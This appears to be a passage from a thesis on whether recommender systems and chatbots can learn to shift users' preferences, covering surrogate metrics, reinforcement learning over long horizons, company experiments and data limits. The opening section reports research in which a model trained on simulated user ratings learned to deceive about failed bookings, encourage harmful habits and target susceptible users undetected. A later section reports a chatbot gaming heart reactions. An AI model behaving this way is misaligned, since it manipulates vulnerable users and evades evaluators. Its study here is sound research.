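### Harmful behaviour learned from simulated feedback

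Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to please simulated users. These users were played by other language models, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. Before this training, the model's answers were almost entirely unproblematic. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to reply more as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth. The model explored only through the ordinary randomness in its word choice.

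The conversations were very short:

| Setting | Model's turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful habits when users wanted approval |
| Booking | 2 | To hide failed bookings or steer users away from booking |
| Advice | 2 | To make users more likely to take a harmful action |
| Politics | 1 | To agree with users' views, however extreme |

The four settings contained 28 narrower ones, such as gambling or flight booking, and another language model wrote 3,200 starting situations for each of the 28. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

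The training used little data. In most runs, each round used 160 starting situations per environment, so the model learned from ten good conversations and ten bad ones. Five rounds would then take 800 conversations. If the figure applies separately to each combination of topic and user type in the therapy setting, the total would be about 19,000. Even that is far fewer than the million episodes that the thesis used to train its polarising recommender.

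In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward harmful replies. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them and behave harmfully towards them, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. At first, the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up experiments, where half of the users were susceptible, the model learned even faster when the only clue was the user's favourite colour. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more cautious, and so less likely to try harmful replies.

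When nothing in the starting situations distinguished susceptible users from others, the model had to identify them from the conversation itself. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The usual precautions worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the model to replace lies with subtler steering. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models, so a company could train such a model without noticing.

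We can learn much less from the experiment about slow changes in preference. Nothing in it takes weeks, and in most of the settings the users' preferences don't change at all. The users approve of certain replies from the start, and the model learns to produce those replies. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, which changes people more deeply and for longer. The advice setting comes closest to a delayed effect, because a reply can influence what the user does and hence how they rate the next reply, but the researchers call that set-up unrealistic.

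They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. We would also expect this result if immediate rewards were much easier to learn from, so we can't tell from it how much a better method would help.

### Longer conversations

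Training methods for longer conversations have improved since then. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model on complete conversations with a simulated user. For each task, it samples a group of conversations and reinforces the model's replies according to how well each conversation did compared with the rest of the group. It also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies, giving the model some of the step-by-step feedback that real users rarely provide.

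*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that such training can extend what a model is able to do. The gains come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less from choosing better individual steps. The trained model's advantage can shrink or even reverse when it has fewer interactions to complete a task. Training can therefore help a model carry out a long strategy, not just select among strategies it already knows, and a system would need this ability, among others, to influence someone over weeks. But the paper studies agents working on tasks, where mistakes are usually easier to notice than a slightly wrong move in a month-long relationship.

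A model trained on longer conversations doesn't necessarily learn longer strategies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained on whole conversations with simulated users learned some of the same ways to exploit the scoring as one trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once. The reward for a whole conversation is spread over many turns, so a trick that raises the score immediately is probably much easier to discover than a plan that raises it only later.

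None of these experiments rewards a model for outcomes weeks later. Zhu and colleagues came closer with their mental health chatbot, but most of the signals they used arrived before the long-term outcome.

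## Early signals that stand in for later outcomes

A company can judge an action without waiting weeks if something it can measure today predicts the later outcome. This early measurement is called a surrogate. Clinical trials, for example, often check patients' blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. A good surrogate can greatly reduce the data a system needs to learn about slow effects, but a system that relies on a bad one will misjudge those effects however much data it has.

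### When a surrogate works

Suppose a company randomly assigns an action A and cares about a later outcome Y. An early measurement S is a valid surrogate if, once we know S and the person's background X, the action tells us nothing further about the outcome:

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X).

All of the action's effect on the outcome Y must therefore pass through the surrogate S. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adds that the link between S and Y must be the same in the company's old data as in its new experiment. If so, the company can use the old data to predict Y from S and X. Statisticians call this prediction a surrogate index. The company can then run a short experiment and compare the average prediction for each action.

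*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a website with 100 possible designs for a page that leads to a checkout. If the checkout works the same way for everyone, a click is a surrogate for a sale. The site can estimate a design's sales by multiplying its click rate by the share of all checkout visitors who buy. If 10% of visitors click and 5% of those buy, comparing two designs by clicks takes about 1/22 as many visitors as comparing them by sales.

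Clicks fail as a surrogate for purchases if one design gets them by advertising a discount that the checkout doesn't offer. People who clicked on that design would buy less often than others who reached the same checkout, so knowing which design people saw would help predict purchases even among those who clicked.

According to *Evaluating for the long term*, Facebook switched off the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and "ad farms" for a random group of users. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Activity after one month was a poor surrogate for later activity because it didn't account for how much clickbait people were seeing, which also affected how active they would be later.

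Reversals like this are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that Netflix gains more from running many short tests than it loses in reliability. But two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora listeners took to respond fully to ads. The known reversals also tend to involve changes to content quality, where we would most expect a recommender to affect what people want.

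A surrogate index that companies learn from logs will exaggerate how much this week's watching contributes to retention, because people with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to stay next month. An action can even raise short-term engagement while lowering retention, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

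Pinterest's engineers screened about a thousand candidate signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that clicks on images seemed to predict that an occasional user would become a regular one. Once the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen, users who clicked more were less likely to become regulars. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs with or without this adjustment.

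Surrogates can still work well over long periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose discounts for *Boston Globe* subscribers. After one month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing discounts by short-term revenue alone had no detectable benefit. The discounts chosen by the index also did about as well as those chosen with the full 18 months of data, although, according to *Evaluating for the long term*, this last comparison had little statistical power.

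It is difficult to find an early signal that tracks a slow change in preference. Ratings would have been a misleading signal in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot experiment, because the warm chatbot's advantage in ratings shrank over the month while people's sadness at leaving it grew.

### Updating value estimates from day to day

Reinforcement learning has a general way of building surrogates. The value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from that state onwards. Instead of waiting for people's final totals, as the direct method does, temporal difference learning moves today's estimate towards

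today's reward + the estimated value of tomorrow's state.

The system can use a next-day estimate of a person's future listening in place of the later outcome. Suppose it predicts 40 hours of future listening for a daily listener and 10 for an occasional one. If a recommendation raises the chance that an occasional listener becomes a daily one by two percentage points, the system can credit the recommendation the next day with 0.6 extra hours of future listening, without following that person for two months.

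This reduces the noise in two ways. The system estimates a state's value using data from everyone who reaches it, however they got there. And if two actions lead to the same state, the system uses the same estimate of what follows for both, so any error in that estimate cancels out when it compares them.

Cheikhi and Russo tested this in a simulation with 120 steps and five possible states at each step. Temporal difference learning had about a fifth of the direct method's squared error when estimating the value of a state, and as little as a hundredth when estimating the difference in value between two states. For such differences, the direct method's error grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of temporal difference learning stayed the same and depended instead on how soon the paths from the two states met.

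In Spotify's example, the direct method needs 1,800 times as many users as the short-sighted one. A factor of 60 comes from the length of a user's stay, and day-to-day updates could remove much of it. The remaining factor of 30 comes from counting reactions to everything else the person sees on the same day, so removing it requires a narrower reward.

However, lasting changes in preference reduce the benefit. If a month with a warm chatbot leaves people in a different state from other users, the two groups' paths don't meet for a long time. In another of Cheikhi and Russo's simulations, the advantage over the direct method disappeared when paths from different starting points met only at the end.

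### When the record leaves out the preference

Day-to-day updates give wrong estimates if the recorded state doesn't reflect the change in the person. Suppose a chatbot gives a random half of its new users one unusually warm conversation. Those users become a little attached and return on 12 of the next 30 days, while the others return on 10. If the system records only that each person has had one conversation, the two groups look identical the next morning. The system then assigns both the average value of 11 days and doesn't credit the warm conversation with the two extra days.

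More users don't reduce the error, because noise isn't the cause. It also doesn't help much if the groups look different a week later, since the system has already merged them in its estimate for the first morning.

One remedy is to add up several days of actual rewards before switching to an estimate. This gives a delayed effect time to appear but brings back some of the noise. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) breaks the variance of a direct estimate into contributions from successive segments of a person's history, and finds a similar structure in an upper bound for multi-step updates.

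Another remedy is to record more about each person. But complete histories rarely repeat, so a full record would make the method as noisy as the direct one. In the website example, recording which page each visitor came from would protect against misleading designs but remove the method's entire advantage over the direct one. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a system should learn which details to keep.

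A system that influences preferences therefore needs a short record of behaviour that changes soon after the preferences do, rather than a measurement of the preferences themselves.

Companies face a related problem when they use a short test to judge a permanent change. The change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so a surrogate measured in the first week misses part of its effect. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) uses value estimates from reinforcement learning to extrapolate beyond the test. This method, again, works only if the recorded state captures what is changing.

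### Spotify's shortcut

Spotify's engineers avoided much of this difficulty by deciding in advance what the slow effect would look like. Maystre and colleagues value the recommendation of an unfamiliar podcast at

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days),

where return days are the days in the following 59 on which the person listens to the show again. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days has a value of 0.3 days. One with a 6% chance and nine return days has a value of 0.6, so the system prefers it even though fewer people will try it.

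Maystre and colleagues used the first listen as the surrogate. They assumed that once someone has tried a show, the number of days they return to it doesn't depend on whether they found it through a recommendation or by searching. They could therefore learn the expected return days from everyone who had discovered the show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier. They needed data from a particular recommendation slot only to estimate the chance of a first listen, which they could observe immediately. They also counted only listening to the recommended show, which removed the noise from everything else people played.

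The team tested the method in twelve markets on the banner at the top of the home screen. Each person got one recommendation, and the team tracked their listening to that show for 60 days. One group got the show they were most likely to try, another got the show with the highest long-term value, and two more got shows chosen by simplified versions of the long-term method.

For 37% of users, all the methods picked the same show. Among the other 63%, the full long-term method produced fewer first listens than the short-term one, but 32% more days and 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show. The predicted number of return days closely matched the actual number, which supports the assumption that how users find a show makes little difference.

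The 81% figure doesn't measure how much people's total listening rose, because some of the extra minutes may have replaced time spent on other podcasts. In the nine-week test on a row of recommendations, total podcast listening rose by 1.7%, and the number of people who discovered a show they kept listening to rose by 5.4%.

### Did Spotify's system learn to shape habits?

In one sense, the system did learn to shift preferences. It learned which shows become habits for which listeners, and it recommends those shows because of the later listening, so it would choose differently if the habits didn't form. But the engineers supplied the hypothesis about habits and the formula for valuing them, which left the system only the numbers to estimate. People's tastes may not have changed either, since some listeners may have found a show they would always have liked.

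The method also excludes many other kinds of influence, because Maystre and colleagues assume that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to any other. If a political podcast gave someone an appetite for more extreme ones, the system wouldn't credit the first podcast with the additional listening. For the same reason, the system couldn't learn the strategy of Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender, which showed people articles from the opposing side so that they would click more on articles from their own.

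Maystre and colleagues accept that recommendations probably have such indirect effects, but left them out to keep the system simple. Including them would mean learning how every show affects the appeal of every other, which would take far more data.

They also developed a version for shows people already know. It multiplies the effect of a reminder on whether someone listens today by the effect of listening today on their later habit. A reminder therefore has little value for someone who would have listened anyway, and more for someone whose habit has lapsed. This comes closer to deliberately maintaining a habit, but the team had tried it only on old data.

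### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained a recommender directly to minimise the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). People usually return within hours, so the system gets its reward much sooner than "retention" might suggest.

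Other models predict whether a person will watch, like or share each video, and the system picks eight weights for combining these predictions. The app then shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. Choosing eight weights leaves the system much less to explore than choosing directly among millions of videos, though it also limits the strategies the system can find.

Return times depend on many things besides the videos, including weekends and events in the news. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues divide each return time by its predicted value. They also train separate policies for frequent and occasional users, and add people's immediate reactions as an extra reward to guide learning between visits.

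Value estimates give earlier visits credit for what happens at later ones, but each successive visit counts 5% less than the one before. For someone who opens the app four times a day, a visit a week from now counts about 24% as much as one now, and a visit a month from now about 0.2%. The system can therefore learn to build a habit over several days, but it has almost no incentive to start a change whose benefit comes only after a month.

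In a live test against an older way of choosing the weights, the system's advantage grew for about 100 days. By then, people were opening the app 0.450% more often and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was up by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues regard even a 0.01% change in retention as statistically significant on a platform this large. The system kept learning throughout the test, so its growing advantage may reflect a better policy, users gradually forming a habit, or both.

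Later systems mostly report similarly small gains in retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that estimates the long-term value of a viewer's relationship with a creator, much as Spotify does with listeners and podcasts. In a two-month test on the short-video feed, the system raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

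Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system trained on whether people return to the images they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on saved images rose by around 1%, while total time on the app rose by only 0.39%. Pinterest's 2026 system rewards recommendations when deeper activity follows them, and it measures that activity with the signals that passed its screening.

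*RecoMind* (2025) reports a much larger gain, with 8.85% more videos watched in a test on 40 million users, but its system plans only within a single session. In *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Mazoure, Srinath and colleagues (2022) extend this kind of planning by adding a bonus at the end of each session that accounts for how the system's policy changes people's behaviour in later sessions. With an accurate bonus, a system could learn to exploit a slow change in preferences while training on one session at a time. However, estimating the bonus would again require finding a good surrogate.

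### A heart that stands in for retention

Meta applied a similar idea to its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reactions on a person's first day that predicted whether they would still be active 8 to 14 days later. The best predictor was a heart emoji. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active.

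The team trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot. They tested three versions with real users. The reward for each version combined helpfulness and safety with predicted hearts, which had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively, than the version with a weight of 0.

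People give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. Even so, 200,000 replies per version would be enough to detect the larger increase if the reactions were independent. Detecting the resulting change in retention would probably take far more data, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of the surrogate. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a friendly note, and with too much weight on hearts the chatbot learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These lines attract hearts but give users no obvious reason to return. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a similar trick called "metric gaming", in which a company notices that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days. A system that optimises a surrogate may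 find such a shortcut long before it learns to change preferences.

### Selection through company experiments

A company can avoid this weakness by comparing trained policies on retention itself. It might train several policies on immediate reactions, give each to a different group of users for a few months, and keep the one that brings back the most users. No training run uses outcomes from weeks later, but choosing between policies this way favours anything that improves retention, including a change in what people want.

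Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of selection with a simple game. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point on the next step. A learner that counts only immediate rewards should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners hardly ever did. The researchers trained many learners in parallel, periodically replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate.

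This could happen even when the researchers compared learners only on their latest reward. A learner that cooperates now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so its latest reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A short comparison can therefore favour a policy with delayed benefits if that policy has been running for a while.

In one simulated news recommender, copying the best of 20 learners made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders with and without this copying were equally accurate, copying produced extra change only if they were right more than 60% of the time. The simulated users' interests always shifted towards whatever the system showed them, so we can learn little from the experiment about how quickly copying would change real people's interests. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues suggest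 that repeated retraining and tuning could push real recommenders towards long-term manipulation in the same way.

Selection needs relatively little data because it compares whole policies after their small effects have had time to add up. Suppose 80% of users stay for a month, and the effects of a company's candidate policies on retention have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the company tries two candidates on a million users each and keeps the apparent winner, it raises retention by about 0.05 points on average. Twenty rounds, each building on the last winner, would add about one point.

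With only 100,000 users per candidate, about one comparison in eight would be statistically significant, but twenty rounds would still add about 0.7 points if the company kept finding equally good variations and the gains added up. At one month per round, the twenty rounds would take 20 months and 4 million user-months of data.

Changes in preference would account for only part of the gain in retention. If they explained a tenth of the variance in retention between candidates, independently of everything else, they would contribute about a tenth of the gain. The rest might come from better search or fewer crashes. The company wouldn't need to know what caused the gain, so it could select for preference changes without detecting them.

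Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, though most last less than three months. Even short experiments can detect some slow effects. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If this effect follows the same kind of curve as the one for Google's ads, a two-week test captures about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

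Managers also influence which policies survive. They often want to know why a measure moved, and they weigh costs and benefits that the measure leaves out, so they may reject a policy if the reason it improves retention troubles them. Selection is also limited to policies that a person or training process has produced, so finding an all-or-nothing strategy this way is as hard as finding one by random search.

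Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of selection by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's actions went to the next. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. A company could do something similar by moving users to a different policy every day. That would make slow preference changes harder to select for, but the company would also lose its best way of checking whether a policy harms people over time.

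## What pooling millions of users can and cannot do

The argument that scale removes people's protection depends on pooling, which means training one policy on many users' data. Pooling averages out noise that would hide a slow effect in any one person, but it can't make a four-week outcome arrive sooner or remove an error that all the users share.

### Averaging over many people

If people's ratings vary independently, the error in their average falls with the square root of the number of people. With a standard deviation of 21 points, as in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the average rating from 100 people is typically off by 2.1 points, and the average from a million by 0.02.

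Pooling also lets a system rely on fresher data. For one person who gives a rating a day, with noise of 25 points and a drift of 0.2 points a day, the best averaging window was 31.5 days. The best window is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of daily ratings, so with 10,000 similar users it is about 21.5 times shorter, or a day and a half. The typical error falls by the same factor, from 5.5 points to 0.25.

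However, that is the error in the group's average, and "similar" here means that everyone's preferences drift at the same speed. Suppose instead that individual speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points a day around the average of 0.2, in line with the value assumed earlier for the chatbot experiment. A system that estimated one person's current preference from that person's recent ratings alone would typically be off by about 7.6 points. Data from millions of other users could let it correct exactly for the average drift, but the error would fall only to 7.4 points, because most of the person's drift is specific to them.

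Pooled data can also go out of date for everyone at once. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta also trained a model to predict which of two replies paid annotators would find more engaging. A version trained on data up to September 2024 was right 72.5% of the time on the September batch but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. The drop shows how quickly a large stock of data can become less useful, but it doesn't measure how fast people's tastes changed, because the chatbots and conversations had changed too. In a live test, training on prompts from the latest chatbot's conversations instead of older ones raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

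### Thirteen rounds a year

If a system has to wait four weeks to see the outcome of each change to its policy, it can complete 13 rounds of learning in a year, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. A company could start a new group of users every day to get daily results. But each result would come from a policy chosen at least four weeks earlier, so the system could still make only about 13 improvements a year that each build on the results of the last.

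More users do shorten the wait between model updates, because a company has to collect enough data to be reasonably confident that a new version is better. According to *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026), the best interval between updates is approximately inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. If an improvement is half as large relative to the noise, the company should wait four times as long. Quadrupling the number of users who supply data each day cancels this out. Being more careful adds relatively little to the wait, since each tenfold cut in the acceptable risk of a bad update lengthens it by the same amount.

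Thirteen rounds are plenty if the system only has to choose among a fixed list of policies. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) analyses a learner that has K options and T trials, but sees results only at the end of each of M rounds. The method divides each round's trials equally among the remaining options, then drops any that are clearly worse than the best. In the last round, it uses only the option with the best average so far.

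Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's worst-case regret, compared with using the best option from the start, is

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

A learner that could update after every trial would have a regret of about √(KT). With 100 million trials, where each trial is one user followed for four weeks, the cost of having fewer rounds disappears quickly:

| Rounds | Worst-case regret, relative to updating after every trial |
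|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 22 times |
| 3 | 3.7 times |
| 4 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 1.3 times |
| 13 | 1.001 times |

*Batched bandit problems* (2015) had already shown that, with two options, about log₂(log T) rounds are enough for T trials, which is about four rounds for 100 million trials. The rounds have to grow steeply. In a four-round plan, the first would use about 18,500 users, the second would bring the total to 2.5 million and the third to 29 million. After those three rounds, or twelve weeks, the learner would make its final choice and give the winning policy to the remaining 71 million.

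A stricter standard also requires the learner to take full advantage of any large differences between the options. Ignoring constant factors, meeting it takes somewhere between 6 and 18 rounds for 100 million trials, so 13 may or may not be enough. Gao and colleagues also find that choosing the size of each round as results come in is hardly better than fixing all the sizes in advance.

*Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) notes that experimenters usually collect data in a few large batches because feedback is delayed and their infrastructure makes frequent changes difficult. Most never adjust an experiment while it is running.

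### When more users can't replace more rounds

Having only a few rounds is a much bigger handicap for a system that has to build a strategy step by step. It can't learn what works in the third week until it knows how to get people to the third week in the right condition. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, leaving doctors with too few patients to learn how to treat the next stage. Users who stop opening an app cause the same problem.

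Huang and colleagues count deployments, where the learner releases a policy, collects data from N users and only then changes the policy. They assume that d known features of each situation and action determine the reward and what happens next. For a strategy with H steps, the worst case requires a number of deployments on the order of

H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Each deployment extends the learner's knowledge by only about log_d(NH) steps, and the logarithm makes extra users a poor substitute for extra rounds. With 100 features and 60 daily steps, the formula gives 15 deployments for a million users per deployment and 12 for 100 million. The true numbers could be several times larger or smaller, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

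Longer strategies also make each deployment take longer. With a million users and 100 features, the formula gives 7 deployments for a 28-day strategy, which take 196 days if each runs the full 28 days. A 60-day strategy needs 15 deployments of 60 days, which take 900 days, or about two and a half years. So doubling the length of a strategy roughly quadruples the learning time, although the learner could save some time by cutting the early deployments short.

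Wang disproved Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture about how much data long horizons require, but Huang and colleagues show that something similar is true of the number of deployments.

Giving every user the same policy would require far more deployments. If the learner can't randomise and has to use a single fixed policy in each deployment, the worst case requires on the order of d × H deployments, or 6,000 in the 60-day example. Having millions of users therefore reduces the number of deployments mainly when different users get different policies.

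With an enormous number of users, the learner could in theory do without rounds by trying every possible strategy at once and keeping the best. For example, a service with 300 million users could give each one a random ten-step sequence. Huang and colleagues exclude this approach because the number of users needed grows exponentially with the length of the strategy.

Even with unlimited data about each action, and therefore no noise, a learner may still need several rounds to decide what to try next. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) considers a learner that gets perfect information about every action it tries, as if it had tried that action on infinitely many users. The paper proves that no fixed number of rounds is enough for all problems, unless the learner tries an impractically large number of different actions. The number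 of rounds has to grow at least as fast as log(log d), where d is again the number of features. This is only about 2.6 for a million features, so the result doesn't rule out learning in 13 rounds.

These are worst cases. For gradual changes like those researchers have measured, a system may be able to learn how to shift preferences by comparing a few constant policies. The need for many rounds would then protect people mainly from strategies whose later steps depend on getting the earlier ones right.

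### Shocks that everyone shares

Some of the variation in people's behaviour comes from events that affect everyone, such as an election, the summer holidays or a redesign of the app. Averaging over more users doesn't reduce it. Suppose shared events move the average rating up or down by about 1 point from month to month, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 21 points. If a company compares this month's average with last month's, the standard error is

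√(2 × (1² + 21²/n)),

where n is the number of users each month. Individual noise contributes as much as shared events when n is 441. Beyond that, more users help less and less, and the standard error never falls below 1.4 points. The company could therefore never reliably detect an effect smaller than about 4 points this way.

Running both policies at once on randomly assigned groups solves most of this problem, because the effect of shared events cancels when the company subtracts one group's average from the other's. With a million people in each group, it could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a point. Nie and colleagues tested Meta's new chatbots against the current one this way, usually with 10% of traffic on each. They also plotted the growth in engagement over the whole period, but caution that the new chatbots didn't cause all of it.

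A shock doesn't cancel out if it changes how well a policy works. For example, extra ads may bother people more during holiday shopping. If a policy's effect varies from month to month with a standard deviation of half a point, a single month's test will typically miss the long-run effect by half a point, no matter how many people take part. Averaging over 13 separate months reduces this error to about 0.14 points. A system whose influence must work all year therefore has to wait for different conditions to occur.

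### When users affect one another

Comparing random groups also assumes that the policy for one group doesn't affect the other. This may be reasonable for private conversations with a chatbot, but not for a social network. Suppose a warm chatbot directly raises a user's interest in AI companionship by 4 points, and hearing about it from friends adds another 2 points if all of the user's friends have it. If an experiment gives the chatbot to a random half of users, about half of each user's friends will have it, whichever group the user is in. Users with the chatbot gain 5 points and users without it gain 1, so the experiment finds a difference of 4 points, but giving the chatbot to everyone would raise interest by 6.

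The error can go the other way if users compete for attention. When a feed promotes some people's posts, those posts may draw attention away from other people's. The difference between promoted and unpromoted users will then overstate the effect of promoting everyone's posts.

A company can reduce this interference by giving everyone in a city the same policy, but people in a city also share local events. If it assigns policies to 200 cities of 50,000 users each, with a correlation of only 0.001 between users in the same city, the 10 million users provide about as much information as 196,000 independent ones. Choosing cities carefully and adjusting for their past behaviour can recover some of the loss.

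Interference affects what a system learns as well as what its engineers can measure. A system that credits each action only with the later behaviour of the person who saw it won't learn that a change in one person's tastes spreads to their friends. It could miss a profitable strategy that works mainly through conversations between users, even if it has data on all of them.

### If only a few people respond

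Pooling can hide a large effect on a small share of users. If only 2% of users respond to a policy, the average effect is a fiftieth of the effect on those who do. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting this average takes 2,500 times as many people as if everyone responded. Detecting the 5.83-point difference in interest in AI companionship took about 310 people per group. If only 2% of people responded, each by 5.83 points, it would take about 775,000 per group.

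This is far easier if the company can identify the responsive users beforehand. It then needs 310 of them per group, and has to screen 50 times as many users, or 15,500, to find them.

Real systems would recognise them imperfectly. If a system correctly flags a share h of the people who respond and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the number of users it must look through grows by a factor of

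(0.02h + 0.98f)/(0.02h)².

If a system flagged 75% of the people who respond and 20% of everyone else, the factor would be about 940, nearly 19 times as large as with perfect recognition. Flagging only 1% of everyone else would reduce it to about 110. When only 2% of people respond, most of the difficulty is in not flagging the other 98%.

A language model may learn to pick up cues about which users will respond, even if nobody tells it to look for them. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. The cues were in the text, so the model could try different behaviour on different people from the start.

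### Hidden types

Sometimes nothing identifies a person's type until they react. Suppose half of users like warmth and half dislike it equally strongly. A chatbot gives each user one warm reply and one neutral reply and records the difference between their reactions. The average difference across users is zero, so a system that uses only averages will estimate that warmth has no effect, even with a billion users.

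The system can still discover the types by measuring each person twice. Those who preferred the warm reply the first time will tend to prefer it again, which wouldn't happen if the differences were only noise. If the noise in a single difference is ten times the size of the true preference, detecting this pattern takes about 78,000 people. If everyone liked warmth, detecting the effect would take only 780 people, measured once each. Hidden types increase the number of people needed a hundredfold in this example because that number grows with the fourth power of the ratio of noise to effect, instead of the square.

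With more types, even pairs of reactions may not reveal the pattern, so the system has to compare three or more reactions from each person. Theorists call the general version of this problem a latent Markov decision process, in which each user belongs to one of several hidden types that react differently to actions. In the worst case, the data needed to find a good policy grow exponentially with the number of types. The problem is much easier if the types differ clearly in their early behaviour, or if other information about users reveals their types.

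After a system has learned the types, it still has to infer which type a new user is. In the example, identifying the type correctly 90% of the time takes about 164 measurements of that user, or 16 days at ten a day. Data from other people can shorten this only by revealing better ways to test the user. If the preference were half as large as the noise instead of a tenth, seven measurements would be enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender could identify its simulated users' politics within a few recommendations because the users differed so much.

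If a strategy takes a month, spending 16 days on identification would use more than half of that time. A system might do better to start with the policy that works best on average and adjust it as it learns about the person, even if many people get the wrong treatment at first.

### Few users give feedback

Most users of deployed assistants never say what they think of a reply. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart emojis, built a training set with 100,000 replies that had received a heart. At a rate of about one heart per thousand replies, collecting that many takes around 100 million replies.

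The live test covered at least a million prompts per version, but the 9.7% increase in hearts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send many prompts and habitually give hearts. If this raised the variance by more than 17%, the result would no longer be significant. The 28% increase for the more strongly trained version would still be significant after allowing for this.

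Users give far more feedback in their follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 108 real conversations for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found that more than half of users' later messages contained some feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Nearly all of it was negative, and the rare praise was sometimes misleading because some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests. The researchers used the content of the complaints to generate better replies and trained a model on those. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

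Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They asked models to revise real replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, another language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

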